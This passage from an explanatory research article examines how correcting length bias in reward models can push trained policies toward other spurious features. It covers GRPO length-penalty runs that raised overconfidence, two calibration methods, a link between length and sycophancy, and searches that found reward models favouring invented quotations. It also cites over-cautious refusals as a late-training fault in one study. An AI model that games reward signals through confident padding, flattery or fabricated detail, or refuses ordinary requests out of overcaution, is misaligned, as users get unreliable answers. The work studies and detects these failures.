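The trained models then answered new questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On TriviaQA, the models answered in their own words and stated how likely they were to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked these answers.

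| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

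Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence was uninformative.

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth and left the MMLU score unchanged. But the model got far more open questions wrong, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of which answers were wrong. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems. Neither appeared in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused them, not reinforcement learning in general. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

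The results only partly support Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that the policy shifted from earning reward through length to earning it through confidence. The explanation is plausible because earlier work found that reward models tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones, and a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 with the strongest one. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy, so the model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often without lowering its confidence to match.

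The researchers did not check whether confidence earned the trained policy more reward at a given length, or whether the penalty made it decline more questions. Both measurements could strengthen the case. If the small rise in confidence was incidental, the result is overcorrection rather than substitution.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent, and at λ = 4 the changes in confidence and accuracy are borderline significant. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

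Li and colleagues' flat length penalty also made one model less accurate in mathematics. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the quality of the answers still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. However, the trivia results for DIR showed that shorter answers need not be less accurate.

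### Two published corrections on five reward models

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods for removing length bias. The calibration method of Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large set of answers and subtracts it from the scores. The method in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long answers from short ones and removes it, much as concept erasure does.

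For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best. This is *best-of-N selection*, which substitutes for training a policy and takes less compute. The prompts were 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

On the general requests, calibration reduced the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04, averaging absolute values over the five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones selection compares, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The two results can differ because some questions need longer answers than others. For example, a curve fitted to answers about both recipes and capital cities can remove the overall trend but still correct wrongly for length when two recipes are compared.

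The table shows the within-prompt correlations on the general requests and how often, adjusted for length, an LLM judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
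| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

After calibration, all three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On the mathematics problems, all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points with the RM-RB2 model and by about a point on average.

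Removing the direction gave higher win rates in four of the five models. It did worst on the RM-RB2 model, which had slightly favoured shorter answers to begin with. Three of the researchers, including both lead authors, also developed this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Most of these changes are small. Calibration moved win rates by less than 2 points either way, and the researchers used its standard strength without tuning it for each model. They did not measure other spurious features, so they cannot say whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

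### Length and sycophancy

Substitution can happen only if spurious features are connected in the answers a policy might write. Fein and colleagues found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models, along with preferences for the styles of particular models.

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length and sycophancy go together by analysing 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They used only posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster. Answers that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter (interval 109 to 140), or roughly 20 words, after adjusting for the model and the post. Six of the eight models showed this pattern.

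A penalty on length could therefore favour answers that simply agree with the user. But the data show only an association between shorter answers and sycophancy, and it depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the researchers used a separate one-word verdict from each model, they found no reliable link with length. In other work, Beigi and colleagues found that sycophancy was associated with longer answers. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly.

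### The limits of tests on fixed answers

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a larger test set, or one that covers more biases, cannot catch these failures in every case. In some situations, the same reward model and correction can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the starting model, while every possible score on the fixed answers stays the same. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

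The proof describes each answer by three numbers, for length, another spurious feature and true quality. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. In the fixed answers, the three are uncorrelated. In the starting models' own answers, length is correlated with the other two, by amounts that differ between models. When training stops rewarding length, the policy also loses some of any feature that tends to accompany length in its own answers. The average of each other feature changes by −1/β times its correlation with length. The table uses β = 1.

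| Correlation of length with the other spurious feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The name "substitution" is misleading in the third row, because the other spurious feature becomes weaker. The definition includes any change in that feature, up or down. The theorem would still hold if the definition included only increases, since reversing the sign of the first correlation makes that feature rise by 0.5.

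The theorem assumes that rewards and features stay within bounds and that training reaches the best policy in the formula above, which real training only approaches. It also requires starting models whose answers differ from the fixed ones. If the developer samples the test answers from the starting model and knows β, she can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, because the sample will contain few of them.

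The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Tests on fixed answers are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained policies on ten reward models of varying accuracy. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest of four policies, although the policies' scores differed by only 1.2 points.

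Corrections often change the scale of the rewards as a side effect, which rankings also miss. In the toy case, doubling every corrected reward doesn't change the order of the answers, but it has the same effect as halving β and raises the share of confidently wrong answers from 51 to 67 percent.

A second theorem shows that testers can tell the outcomes apart if they know the average true quality and the average of each spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those averages define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is listing the spurious features and finding a trustworthy measure of quality.

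Published work seldom provides this information. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. They found evidence that true quality fell in some setting for five of the methods, though for two of these the evidence came from their own tests. Another twelve papers reported that the trained policy improved but did not track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure a trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature that a length penalty seems especially likely to affect.

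### Running the check

The theorems and experiments suggest a procedure for a developer who has corrected a reward model.

1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families.
2. List the features to measure, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Choose a measure of correctness that does not depend on the reward model, such as questions with known answers.
3. Train each starting policy once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. Keep the prompts, the number of steps and β the same, and repeat with several random seeds.
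4. Give all the trained policies the same new prompts and measure the listed features in their answers. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in the user's opinion can measure sycophancy.
5. Compare the corrected runs with the uncorrected ones, separately for each starting policy, and classify the outcome.
6. If quality fell, repeat the training with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction may have removed useful information or shifted the policy towards another bias.

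In the first toy case, no weaker correction would help. Removing the whole length bonus lowers quality from 0.44 to 0.40, and removing half of it still lowers quality to 0.42.

The developer should also record the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after the correction. If it has changed a lot, she can rescale the corrected scores and train again to see how much of the effect came from the change in scale.

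The check takes 16 training runs, one for each combination of two starting policies, two rewards and four seeds. Testing the three weaker corrections would add 24 more. That is affordable for small models. The GRPO experiment used 12 runs, and each fit on a single rented GPU, partly because the experiment used LoRA. For a large commercial model, 16 full runs could cost more than the correction is worth, so a developer might start with short runs on smaller models, though the results may not carry over.

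Best-of-N selection takes even less compute because it requires no training. For example, the starting policy can write 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and both versions of the reward model can score the same 32,000 answers. But selection can find only answers that the starting policy already gives fairly often, so it may miss a rare answer that reinforcement learning could gradually make common.

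Using fewer seeds would be risky. A test of 1,000 questions measures one policy's accuracy to within about 3 points, but the wide interval for TriviaQA at λ = 8 suggests that accuracy can differ between training runs by much more than that.

### Searching for unknown biases

The check can detect substitution only among the features the developer measures. A policy that replaced padding with invented quotations would pass a test of length, confidence and sycophancy, unless the quotations made its answers measurably less correct.

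Automated searches can suggest what else to measure. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for unknown biases in LLM judges. The system starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better.

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to display one of the biases, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice. When it picks the worse one, the system asks it to explain its reasoning further.
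3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. The system tests each new bias on a separate set of pairs with objectively correct answers. It keeps those that raise the judge's error rate and uses them in the next round.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These included preferences for unusual information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. Rewriting answers to appeal to these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average.

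The number of biases is probably too high. The system keeps a bias if the error rate rises at all, so one with no real effect could pass by chance about half the time. The main experiment also compares rewritten answers with the originals rather than with neutral rewrites, so part of the rise in errors may come from the teacher's more polished writing.

Length may explain more than Lai and colleagues suggest. On a second benchmark, the rewritten answers raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points. When the researchers cut those answers to their original length, most of the effect disappeared, leaving a rise of 2.2 points. They take this remaining rise as proof that the biases matter apart from length. But cutting an answer can also remove the biased passage or leave the text unfinished, so the test cannot show how much of the effect was due to length.

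Similar searches work on reward models. Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used for training. Lamparth and colleagues report that the search found that the model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong LLM judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The search did not measure confidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses only 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspect preferences in another reward model, including preferences for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training based on such findings made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues and largely preserved their general ability.

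A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the preferred answer in a public benchmark. It found known patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, without being told to look for them. But in one group of questions, none of 95 candidate features passed the tests. Those questions may contain no such signal, or one that the method cannot describe.

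Developers can also correct several biases at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a method that ranks features such as length and confidence by their influence on a reward model's scores, then adjusts only the model's final scoring layer. Across five reward models, one version of the method improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Correcting length and confidence together would have prevented the failure in the toy case, but developers can't tell from the benchmark gains what a policy trained on the corrected scores would do. Similarly, when an automated search finds a bias in fixed answers, the developer still has to add it to the list in step 2 and measure it in what the trained policies write.
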